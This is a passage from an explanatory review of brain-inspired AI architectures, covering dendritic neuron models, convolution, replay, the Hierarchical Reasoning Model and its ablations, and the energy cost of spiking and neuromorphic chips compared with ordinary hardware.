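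new voltage = α × old voltage + input.

Because the rule is linear, a graphics chip can calculate the voltages for all time steps at once instead of one after another. The nonlinear part comes afterwards. With custom code for the chip, the dendrites added almost no running time, and the networks could be as deep as spiking networks of point neurons. Huang and colleagues report that their networks were more accurate and more resistant to noise than the point-neuron networks.

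The source of the improvement is less clear. One of these units, fitted to a simulated layer 5 cell, had 56% of a point neuron's error when a separate strength was learned for each branch at each time step. With constant strengths, the advantage disappeared. Strengths that vary by time step add many adjustable parameters, and a living branch has no obvious mechanism for tracking the time since an experiment began.

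### More units or better units

The suggestion to build networks of ELM neurons led to the most direct test of the budget question. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks in which they could separately change the number of neurons, the complexity of each neuron and the number of connections each neuron had. The two tasks were adding two spoken digits and predicting the next character in Enwik8, a file of 100 million bytes from Wikipedia.

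Networks performed better with more neurons and with more complex neurons. When the number of parameters was fixed, the best network had neither the most neurons nor the most complex ones. On Enwik8, the best network at one parameter count had 512 neurons with 15 memory values each. With four times as many parameters, the best network had 1,024 neurons with 25 memory values each, so the extra parameters were best used to increase both the number of neurons and their complexity.

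Their explanation treats each neuron as a noisy channel. A more complex neuron sends a cleaner signal, while an additional neuron adds a new signal that partly repeats the others. The useful information in the layer is

I = ½ Σ log₂(1 + s ÷ iᵝ), summed over neurons i = 1 to N.

Here s is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and it rises with the neuron's complexity up to a limit. A larger β means that the neurons are more redundant.

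A made-up example shows why a network can carry the most information with a moderate number of moderately complex neurons. Suppose the network has 120 parameters, each neuron uses two for connections, s equals the number of the neuron's internal parameters, and β is 1. Forty neurons with one internal parameter each then carry 2.7 bits in total, ten neurons with ten each carry 8.7, and two neurons with 58 each carry 5.4. The formula's predictions for Enwik8 correlated at 0.98 with the measured results, though the researchers had fitted its constants to those results.

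*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses the same kind of network to study which inputs each neuron should receive. It finds that, when every neuron has a fixed number of synapses, the benefit of matching them to the layout of the senses depends on how complex the neuron is. The best wiring and the best unit may therefore have to be chosen together, so swapping only the unit would be a less informative test.

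These results weaken the assumption that the simplest unit is always best. But the networks with the simplest units were made of small ELM neurons, so their poor results don't show that an ordinary network of the same size would do worse. Spieler and colleagues acknowledge that testing only one family of networks is a limitation of their work.

Transformers may already involve a similar trade-off. Spieler and colleagues ran preliminary experiments on the number and size of a Transformer's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier text bears on the current word. Again, the best setting was between the extremes of many small heads and a few large ones. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the complexity of Transformers lies between their units, whereas the cortex also has complexity inside its units. This distinction depends on what counts as a unit. An engineer could call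 a whole attention head one complex unit, although it outputs many numbers and a neuron sends its result down one axon.

None of these experiments was on the scale of a large language model. Enwik8 contains a millionth of the 10¹⁴ bytes of text that LeCun gave as the amount used to train one. Wu and colleagues also put dendritic units into a Transformer and reached the same conclusion as they had with photographs, but this was a supplementary test. An advantage found in networks of a thousand neurons could grow with size, or disappear once ordinary networks have enough layers to perform the same computations.

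### Chips and the cost of moving data

On today's hardware, a network with complex units can have far fewer parameters and still save no time or energy. Graphics chips work fastest when they multiply full tables of numbers, and a layer with few connections leaves most of its table empty. Chavlis and Poirazi kept the full table and used a mask to set the missing connections to zero. In the example with ten units, the dendritic network has 1,360 weights, but a program that multiplies the whole table still performs 63,520 multiplications. Applying the mask adds operations during training.

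Supporters reply that the idea is sound and the fault lies in current chips and software. Chavlis and Poirazi write that training their networks more efficiently would need custom code, and they expect the design to suit hardware modelled on the brain. Work by Huang and colleagues supports part of this reply, since better code removed nearly all the extra running time that their dendrites added. Spieler and colleagues also found that networks with equal numbers of parameters can differ a lot in running time and memory use. But the best network still lay between the extremes when they held running time or FLOPs equal instead of parameters.

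Wu and colleagues also argue that dendrites could reduce data movement, the largest use of energy in current chips. They cite estimates that adding two numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule), while fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy. In their small example, a layer with dendrites and a layer without them each have 64 weights, but the dendritic layer outputs four numbers instead of eight, so less data has to be stored or sent to the next layer.

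The dendritic layer can keep this advantage during training, even though the program must also store what happened in every branch. With a common output rule, the program needs only one bit per branch, to record whether it was on or off. The 16 branches and four 16-bit outputs then take 80 bits, compared with 128 for the ordinary layer. If the program stored a 16-bit number for every branch instead, the dendritic layer would take 320 bits.

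Four of the researchers are inventors on patents related to this work, so independent measurements would be valuable. The argument is still plausible, and its reason for copying dendrites is different from Segev's. The idea is to do more work locally and send fewer results, which also makes sense for a brain that has to grow and power long axons.

The reply about hardware doesn't explain why accuracy was equal on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters and operations, so a chip that runs dendritic units faster would not change the result. Such a chip could let a company run a larger, possibly more capable network for the same money. The gain would come from cheaper computation, and each parameter would still contribute about as much to accuracy as it does in an ordinary network.

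## Brain-inspired architectures tested against plain ones

Besides dendrites, engineers have copied how brain cells connect, how animals revisit past experience, how fast different brain regions work and how neurons signal. Some of these features became standard in AI. In other designs, experiments later traced the success to a part other than the copied feature.

### Convolution and replay

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two kinds of cell in the visual cortex of cats. A simple cell responds to an edge at a particular angle in one place, and a complex cell responds to an edge at the same angle anywhere in a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated layers modeled on the two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun trained a similar network with backpropagation in 1989, and today's convolutional networks descend from this work.

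Each unit in a convolutional network takes input from a small patch of the picture, as a simple cell in the visual cortex does. Engineers dropped the spikes, the feedback from higher areas and the separation between cells that excite and cells that inhibit. They also added weight sharing, the use of the same filter at every position, so a 5 × 5 filter needs only 25 weights for the whole picture. The cortex has no known way of keeping the weights of distant cells identical.

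One of LeCun's 1989 experiments tested local connections, an idea borrowed from biology, separately from weight sharing, an unbiological addition. He trained small networks on 320 handwritten digits and tested them on 160 others. A fully connected network with one hidden layer and about 3,200 weights got 87% right. A network with local connections and about 1,200 weights got 88.5%, a gain of only two or three digits. Sharing weights in one layer raised the score to 94%, and sharing them in two layers raised it to 98.4%, with slightly fewer weights. Local connections reduced the number of weights, but most of the gain in accuracy came with weight sharing. The network with two shared layers also had about four times as many connections as the local one, so it did more computation.

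Convolution helps most when data are scarce. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and can combine information from any of them. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million pictures, but matched or beat them after training on 300 million.

Replay has a less certain origin. When a rat rests, cells in its hippocampus repeat patterns of activity from its earlier runs, and many neuroscientists think this helps the cortex learn from them. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used a simpler kind of replay in DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. DQN stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them. Successive moments of a game are very similar, and random sampling kept the latest ones from dominating the training. Unlike DQN, the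 hippocampus often replays events in order and much faster than they happened.

Mnih and colleagues also trained the program without replay on five games, and it did worse on all of them. On Breakout its score fell from 317 to 10. This is good evidence that replay helps, whatever inspired it. Long-Ji Lin had already used the technique in 1992 to help programs learn more from each experience, so engineers might have kept it even without the recordings of brain activity in resting rats.

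### More biology, or less

Demis Hassabis and three colleagues argued in 2017 that neuroscience suggests new methods for AI and can support existing ones, since a method the brain also uses is more likely to belong in an intelligent system. They treated biological realism as a guide, not a requirement. In 2023 Anthony Zador and many co-authors called for more basic research on the links between the two fields. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a living one at moving through and handling the physical world. These skills evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and AI was much worse at them than at language and games.

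In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton had argued against building ideas about how minds work into AI systems. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision repeatedly built their understanding of human thinking into their programs. This helped at first, but progress later slowed, and methods that relied on search and learning overtook these programs as computing became cheaper. Sutton concluded that AI researchers should build methods that can make discoveries, rather than build in what people have already discovered.

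Sutton's argument applies more to attempts to build in the contents of minds than to biological ideas in general. He noted that successful vision networks still use convolution. His own field, reinforcement learning, took ideas from research on how animals learn. The history he describes is a reason to doubt a design that divides thinking into parts chosen by its makers, but it can't show whether a particular division helps.

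### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

An unusually well-studied example is HRM, a network with only 27 million parameters that Wang, Li and colleagues presented in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* in June 2025. It solved hard Sudokus, found the shortest path through large mazes, and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, where the language models o3-mini-high and Claude 3.7 scored 34.5% and 21.2%. In each ARC-AGI-1 task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

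That comparison is now out of date. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. HRM is still interesting because it was so small and was trained on only about a thousand examples per task.

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, justified the design with facts about the brain. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas, and the two levels show slower and faster rhythms. Connections also run back from higher areas to lower ones. HRM therefore has a slow module, H, for planning and a fast module, L, for detailed work. Each is an ordinary four-layer Transformer with its own memory:

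L memory ← fast module (L memory, H memory, puzzle), twice  
H memory ← slow module (H memory, L memory), once.

The model runs this cycle twice and then produces an answer. It can do this for up to 16 rounds, starting each new round with the memories from the last. Each round has six module runs of four layers each, so a puzzle can pass through 16 × 6 × 4 = 384 layers, although the model stores only eight layers of weights. Training corrects the model after every round.

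Wang and colleagues also gave biological reasons for HRM's training method. Correcting the weights fully would require storing every step of a round and working backwards through them, which a brain probably can't do. HRM works back only through the last update of each module, which also saves memory. This shortcut is mathematically justified if the network has settled into a steady state.

Wang and colleagues then compared the trained model with mouse cortex. They used the participation ratio, which estimates the number of independent directions in which the activity of a group of units varies. It was 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one, a ratio of 2.98. They wrote that this "closely matches" the ratio of 2.25 between high and low areas of mouse cortex, though the model's ratio is about a third larger. An untrained copy had almost equal values in both modules, so training created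 the difference. But like a brain alignment score, the comparison doesn't show that the resemblance helps the model. They acknowledged that the evidence was correlational.

In the main comparison with a plain network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) scored more than twice as high on ARC-AGI-1 as a Transformer of the same size. But HRM made repeated passes before giving its answer, while the Transformer made only one. Because the models differed in both hierarchy and repetition, the comparison couldn't show which of them had helped.

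### Taking the hierarchy out

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, on tasks that aren't public. The ARC-AGI-1 score is lower than the published one, but not by enough to suggest that the model had merely memorised the public tasks.

The researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and left the rest of the system unchanged. The Transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning of its settings. The two were equal with one round, and HRM did better with more. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the difference.

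Repetition had a much larger effect. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from repetition in training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but allowed only one in the test scored over 15 points higher than a model limited to one round in both. So training with repetition seems to have improved the network's first answers, in addition to any gain from running more rounds in the test.

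Repetition could fairly count in favor of the biological argument, since feedback connections were one of the three principles that Wang and colleagues took from the brain, but the credit would then go to repetition rather than to the hierarchy that gave the model its name. ARC Prize also notes that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already combined a repeated Transformer with a rule for when to stop.

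HRM's score also depended on its training data. The model trained on the example pairs from the tasks it would be tested on, though not on the test answers. When the researchers removed all other tasks from its training, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version. It also received a label for each task instead of the example pairs, so it couldn't attempt a task whose label it hadn't seen in training.

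When asked about the labels, HRM's developers told ARC Prize that giving the model example pairs instead would be a complex engineering problem. They said earlier versions had worked well with example pairs on larger collections of similar tasks, but labels did significantly better on ARC's small collection. ARC Prize didn't check this. In their reply, the developers explained why they used labels but didn't defend the hierarchy.

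### A smaller model without the biology

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces the two modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) with a single two-layer network. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40% and 5% for HRM. The paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

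Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, complained that the biological arguments made it hard to tell which parts of HRM helped and why. In her plainer explanation, one of the two memories holds the current answer and the other the working that led to it. The network improves its working several times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats the process. Keeping both is useful for the same reason that rough notes are useful to a student writing a draft.

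She tested the parts on difficult Sudokus, where a version of TRM with 5 million parameters did best. Each row after the second shows that version with one change.

| Model | Puzzles solved (%) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 | 27 million |
| TRM | 87.4 | 5 million |
| TRM with two separate networks | 82.4 | 10 million |
| TRM with fewer repetitions | 73.7 | 5 million |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut in training | 56.5 | 5 million |

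Using separate networks for the two roles made the model larger and lowered its score. The training shortcut lowered the score far more, almost to the level of HRM. Wang and colleagues had presented this shortcut as more like the brain than full backpropagation, so a biologically plausible feature was probably the main limit on the model's performance. The mathematical justification for the shortcut requires HRM's memories to have settled. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that they are probably still changing when the shortcut is applied, after only four updates.

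The shortcut may also explain why ARC Prize found little benefit in HRM's inner cycles, because a model can't easily learn to use steps that receive no correction. TRM receives corrections for a whole cycle of working and answering, and its score rose from 73.7% to 87.4% with more repetitions.

TRM has few parameters, but it doesn't save computation in proportion, because it passes through 42 layers in each round, compared with 24 for HRM. It also uses task labels and voting over many altered copies of each puzzle. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, pointed out that nobody had yet established how much of TRM's score came from the architecture, the extra computation during the test, or assumptions specific to the tasks. The low parameter count is also less unusual than it seems, since ARC Prize describes an approach in which researchers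 train very small networks to represent the solution to a particular task.

### Later tests of the hierarchy

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) mostly supports ARC Prize's conclusion. It tested HRM and networks with about as many parameters on 500 hard Sudokus. An ordinary Transformer that ran once solved at most 0.4% of them. A Transformer that ran 16 times and had a single memory solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM, with eight layers in each round, a third as many as HRM used.

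The tie is only approximate. Rodrigues and Kang used the released HRM without retraining it, but trained the other networks themselves. The repeated Transformer's score varied greatly during training, from 51.4% at the best point they saved to 25.4% two passes through the data later. They chose the best point using the same 500 puzzles, so a fresh set might give a somewhat lower score. But the gap between a network that repeats and one that doesn't is too large for this to matter.

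They also tested whether the modules behave as a planner and a worker. In Sudoku, when they replaced the slow module's memory with one from a different puzzle, the answer shifted towards the other puzzle. Replacing the fast module's memory had little effect. In mazes, replacing the fast module's memory reduced the share of valid paths by at least 43 percentage points, while replacing the slow module's made little difference until the last round. So which module holds the emerging solution depends on the task, and the names "high-level" and "low-level" don't describe fixed jobs.

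HRM's skill is also narrow. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that HRM, trained only on ordinary 9 × 9 Sudokus, solved 63.5% of them in testing but none of the 4 × 4 ones, which are much easier for people. The paper also proposes a model with 2 million parameters based on a fact about the puzzle instead of the brain: swapping all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku leaves its logic unchanged. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that once HRM reaches a plausible solution, its remaining rounds are mostly redundant. Rodrigues and Kang call HRM a "structured guesser".

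The hierarchy might still help with language. *HRM-Text* (2026) applies the design to a language model and reports competitive results with far less computation and text than usual. But its developers changed the architecture and training objective together, so the result alone doesn't show what the hierarchy contributes. *LoopVL* (2026), a model for pictures and text, takes its hierarchy from HRM-Text. Its developers acknowledge that comparing it with a flat design would require training a separate model.

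*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) describes a more careful comparison for language models. The researchers kept the repeated network, how many times that network ran, the parameters and the training budget the same, and changed only whether the model had a second memory and a fast and slow schedule. These additions gave no consistent benefit. But both memories shared one network, and the researchers were still testing a version with separate modules like those of HRM-Text, so the comparison can't yet rule out that separate modules help. HRM-Text's developers had compared separate modules with a TRM-style design that shares one network.

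### What a fair ablation keeps equal

In each of these cases, biology suggested a design that worked. That is weak evidence that the biological feature caused the improvement, since a new system usually differs from the old one in many ways. LeCun's local wiring came with shared weights, and HRM's hierarchy came with repetition. Only an ablation can show that the biological feature is responsible, and it has to compare versions with and without the feature, trained on the same data with the same number of parameters and operations and equal tuning effort.

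Comparisons between architectures can rarely keep everything else equal. The Transformer that replaced HRM's modules was the same size but did less computation, and matching the computation would have required changing the size or the number of rounds. A good study reports both comparisons. A feature's effect can also depend on the rest of the design. Rudnicka, Szczepanski and Pregowska (2025) tested several kinds of artificial neuron in *Impact of Neuron Models on Spiking Neural Networks performance* and found that accuracy depended on the combination of neuron, network size and learning rule. They used artificial sequences of zeros and ones, so their ranking may not apply to real tasks, but the result is a reason not to swap one part and leave everything else at settings chosen for the old one.

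An ablation that finds no benefit from a feature doesn't prove that the feature is useless. Separate modules may have hurt TRM because it had only a thousand puzzles to learn from and more parameters made it easier to memorise them. The same modules could help a model with more data, but showing this would take new evidence, because the original results no longer count as evidence for the modules.

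### What the 20-watt comparison leaves out

A design can also be worth copying because it saves energy, even if it doesn't improve the answers. The usual argument is that a brain runs on about 20 watts while one AI chip uses hundreds, but the chip may also do much more work each second.

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compared the energy used for each word. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a brain uses

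20 joules a second × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word.

Published measurements of 12 language models on two types of Nvidia chip gave clearly lower figures for energy use. At least for producing text, this contradicts the claim in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) that living networks are still far more energy-efficient than graphics chips.

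The comparison per word is also flawed because it attributes all of the brain's energy use to speech, although the brain also handles vision, keeps the body alive and controls movement. Olin-Ammentorp replies that a person can't switch these functions off. That is true, but a fair comparison would then count them as part of the brain's output. A word from a person and a word from a model may also represent very different amounts of thought.

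He also estimated the energy for each synaptic operation. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.7 spikes a second, a brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips he surveyed performed fewer than 3.5 trillion, but some that used less precise numbers approached or exceeded that figure. The brain does well by this measure only if one spike at a synapse is equivalent to about one multiplication.

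The chips' low energy per word depends on serving many people at once. A model with 10 billion parameters of one byte each occupies 10 gigabytes, and nearly all of that must move from memory to the processor each time the model writes a token. If the chip writes one token for each of 100 users in the same pass, each token's share falls to 0.1 gigabytes. A robot or a hearing aid has only one user, so it can't split the transfer this way. A brain also serves only one user, but its synapses are both its memory and its processor.

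Learning also takes energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, or roughly 22 megawatt-hours over 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a 10-billion-parameter model takes about as much, and larger models take much more. He regards this as a large advantage for people, who also keep learning throughout their lives. But developers need to spend this energy only once, because they can copy the trained model.

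He concludes that engineers should look to biology for more efficient memory and ways for systems to learn while in use, rather than for more efficient arithmetic, which chip companies are already improving quickly. This is a better reason to copy the brain than its 20-watt power consumption, because it is based on what current hardware does badly.

### Spikes and event-driven chips

Spiking networks copy the brain's way of signaling by sending spikes between units instead of graded numbers. Most of their units are versions of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Neuromorphic chips, such as IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, have circuits designed for such units. As Patel and colleagues explain, these chips are event-driven, so a circuit works only when a spike arrives and uses little power between spikes. They also store weights beside the circuits that use them.

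The saving depends on how many spikes a network needs. An ordinary unit with n inputs performs n multiplications and additions. A spiking unit only adds a weight when an input fires. If a share p of the inputs fires at each time step and the network needs T steps to reach an answer, the unit performs

n × p × T additions.

If a tenth of the inputs fire at each step, the network does 0.4 additions per input over four steps and two over 20. An addition takes less energy than a multiplication, but the chip still has to fetch a weight for each one. Judging by the figures Wu and colleagues cite, fetching can take tens of thousands of times as much energy as adding. A network that needs many steps can therefore lose its advantage unless the weights are already close by.

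Many units in ordinary networks also output zero, because a common rule turns negative sums into zero. A chip that skips zeros could therefore save energy on ordinary networks as well as spiking ones. A test of spikes should compare the spiking network with an ordinary one that has just as many zeros. Similarly, a test of dendrites should compare the dendritic network with an ordinary one whose wiring is equally sparse.

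SpikingBrain, a pair of language models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, shows how hard it can be to attribute a model's speed to its spikes. The team reported in September 2025 that its 7-billion-parameter model began answering more than 100 times as fast as a standard Transformer when the input was four million tokens long. But the model also used linear attention, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. That explains the advantage on very long inputs without any need for spikes. The team also started from an existing Transformer, so the small amount of further training, about 150 billion tokens, doesn't measure how much training such a model would need from scratch.

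With spikes, about 69% of the signals were zero, so a chip that skips zeros would do less work. The team ran the models on graphics chips, which gain little from scattered zeros, so the energy saving was a projection.

In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues tested a 370-million-parameter language model on Intel's neuromorphic chip, Loihi 2. It produced text up to three times as fast as Transformer models on a small graphics chip, using half the energy. These early results are encouraging for portable devices, but both the chip and the type of model differed from the baseline. The model avoided ordinary matrix multiplication, and that could save energy on other chips too. Running each model on each chip would separate the effect of the chip from that of the model.

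IBM's NorthPole chip borrows a different feature of the brain by keeping memory close to the processing circuits. It also calculates with low-precision numbers, but it doesn't use spikes, the feature most people associate with neuromorphic computing. Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM, which had earlier built TrueNorth, reported in 2023 that NorthPole classified 25 times as many pictures per joule as a graphics chip made with a comparable manufacturing process, when both ran the same standard image network. A chip can therefore gain a great deal from one feature of the brain without using spikes.

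### Details that serve and details that constrain

Some neuroscientists also doubt that most biological details matter to the brain's algorithms. Whittington and Dorrell say that many details, like the additives in a silicon chip, support whatever algorithm the brain uses, while others rule some algorithms out. They argue that once we know a system is a neural network and what task it performs, relatively few further details constrain its algorithm.

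Two constraints used to explain grid cells, that firing rates can't be negative and that activity uses energy, could also explain why many neurons each respond to one recognisable thing. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, x and y, each between −1 and 1. If each neuron represents one quantity, their rates can be x + 1 and y + 1, with an average of 1 each. If they represent the mixtures (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, each needs √2 added to keep it from going negative, and the average rises to about 1.4. Both codes carry the same information, but the first uses less activity. This explanation doesn't require dendrites or spikes.

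Whittington and Dorrell listed oscillations among the details that probably matter less to the algorithm in most known cases. Wang and colleagues had used the brain's rhythms to justify HRM's two speeds, though they noted that its modules don't correspond to particular frequencies. The HRM ablations are consistent with Whittington and Dorrell's view but can't confirm it, because they were done on a puzzle solver rather than a brain.

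The argument is about explaining brains, so it doesn't tell engineers which features will improve AI. A detail that constrains the brain may be a handicap that a machine can avoid. For example, a brain probably can't run exact backpropagation, but TRM did much better once it used more of it. A detail that only helps carry out the brain's computation can still be useful to an engineer with the same practical problem. Spikes, for instance, might extend a device's battery life without changing which calculations the device performs.
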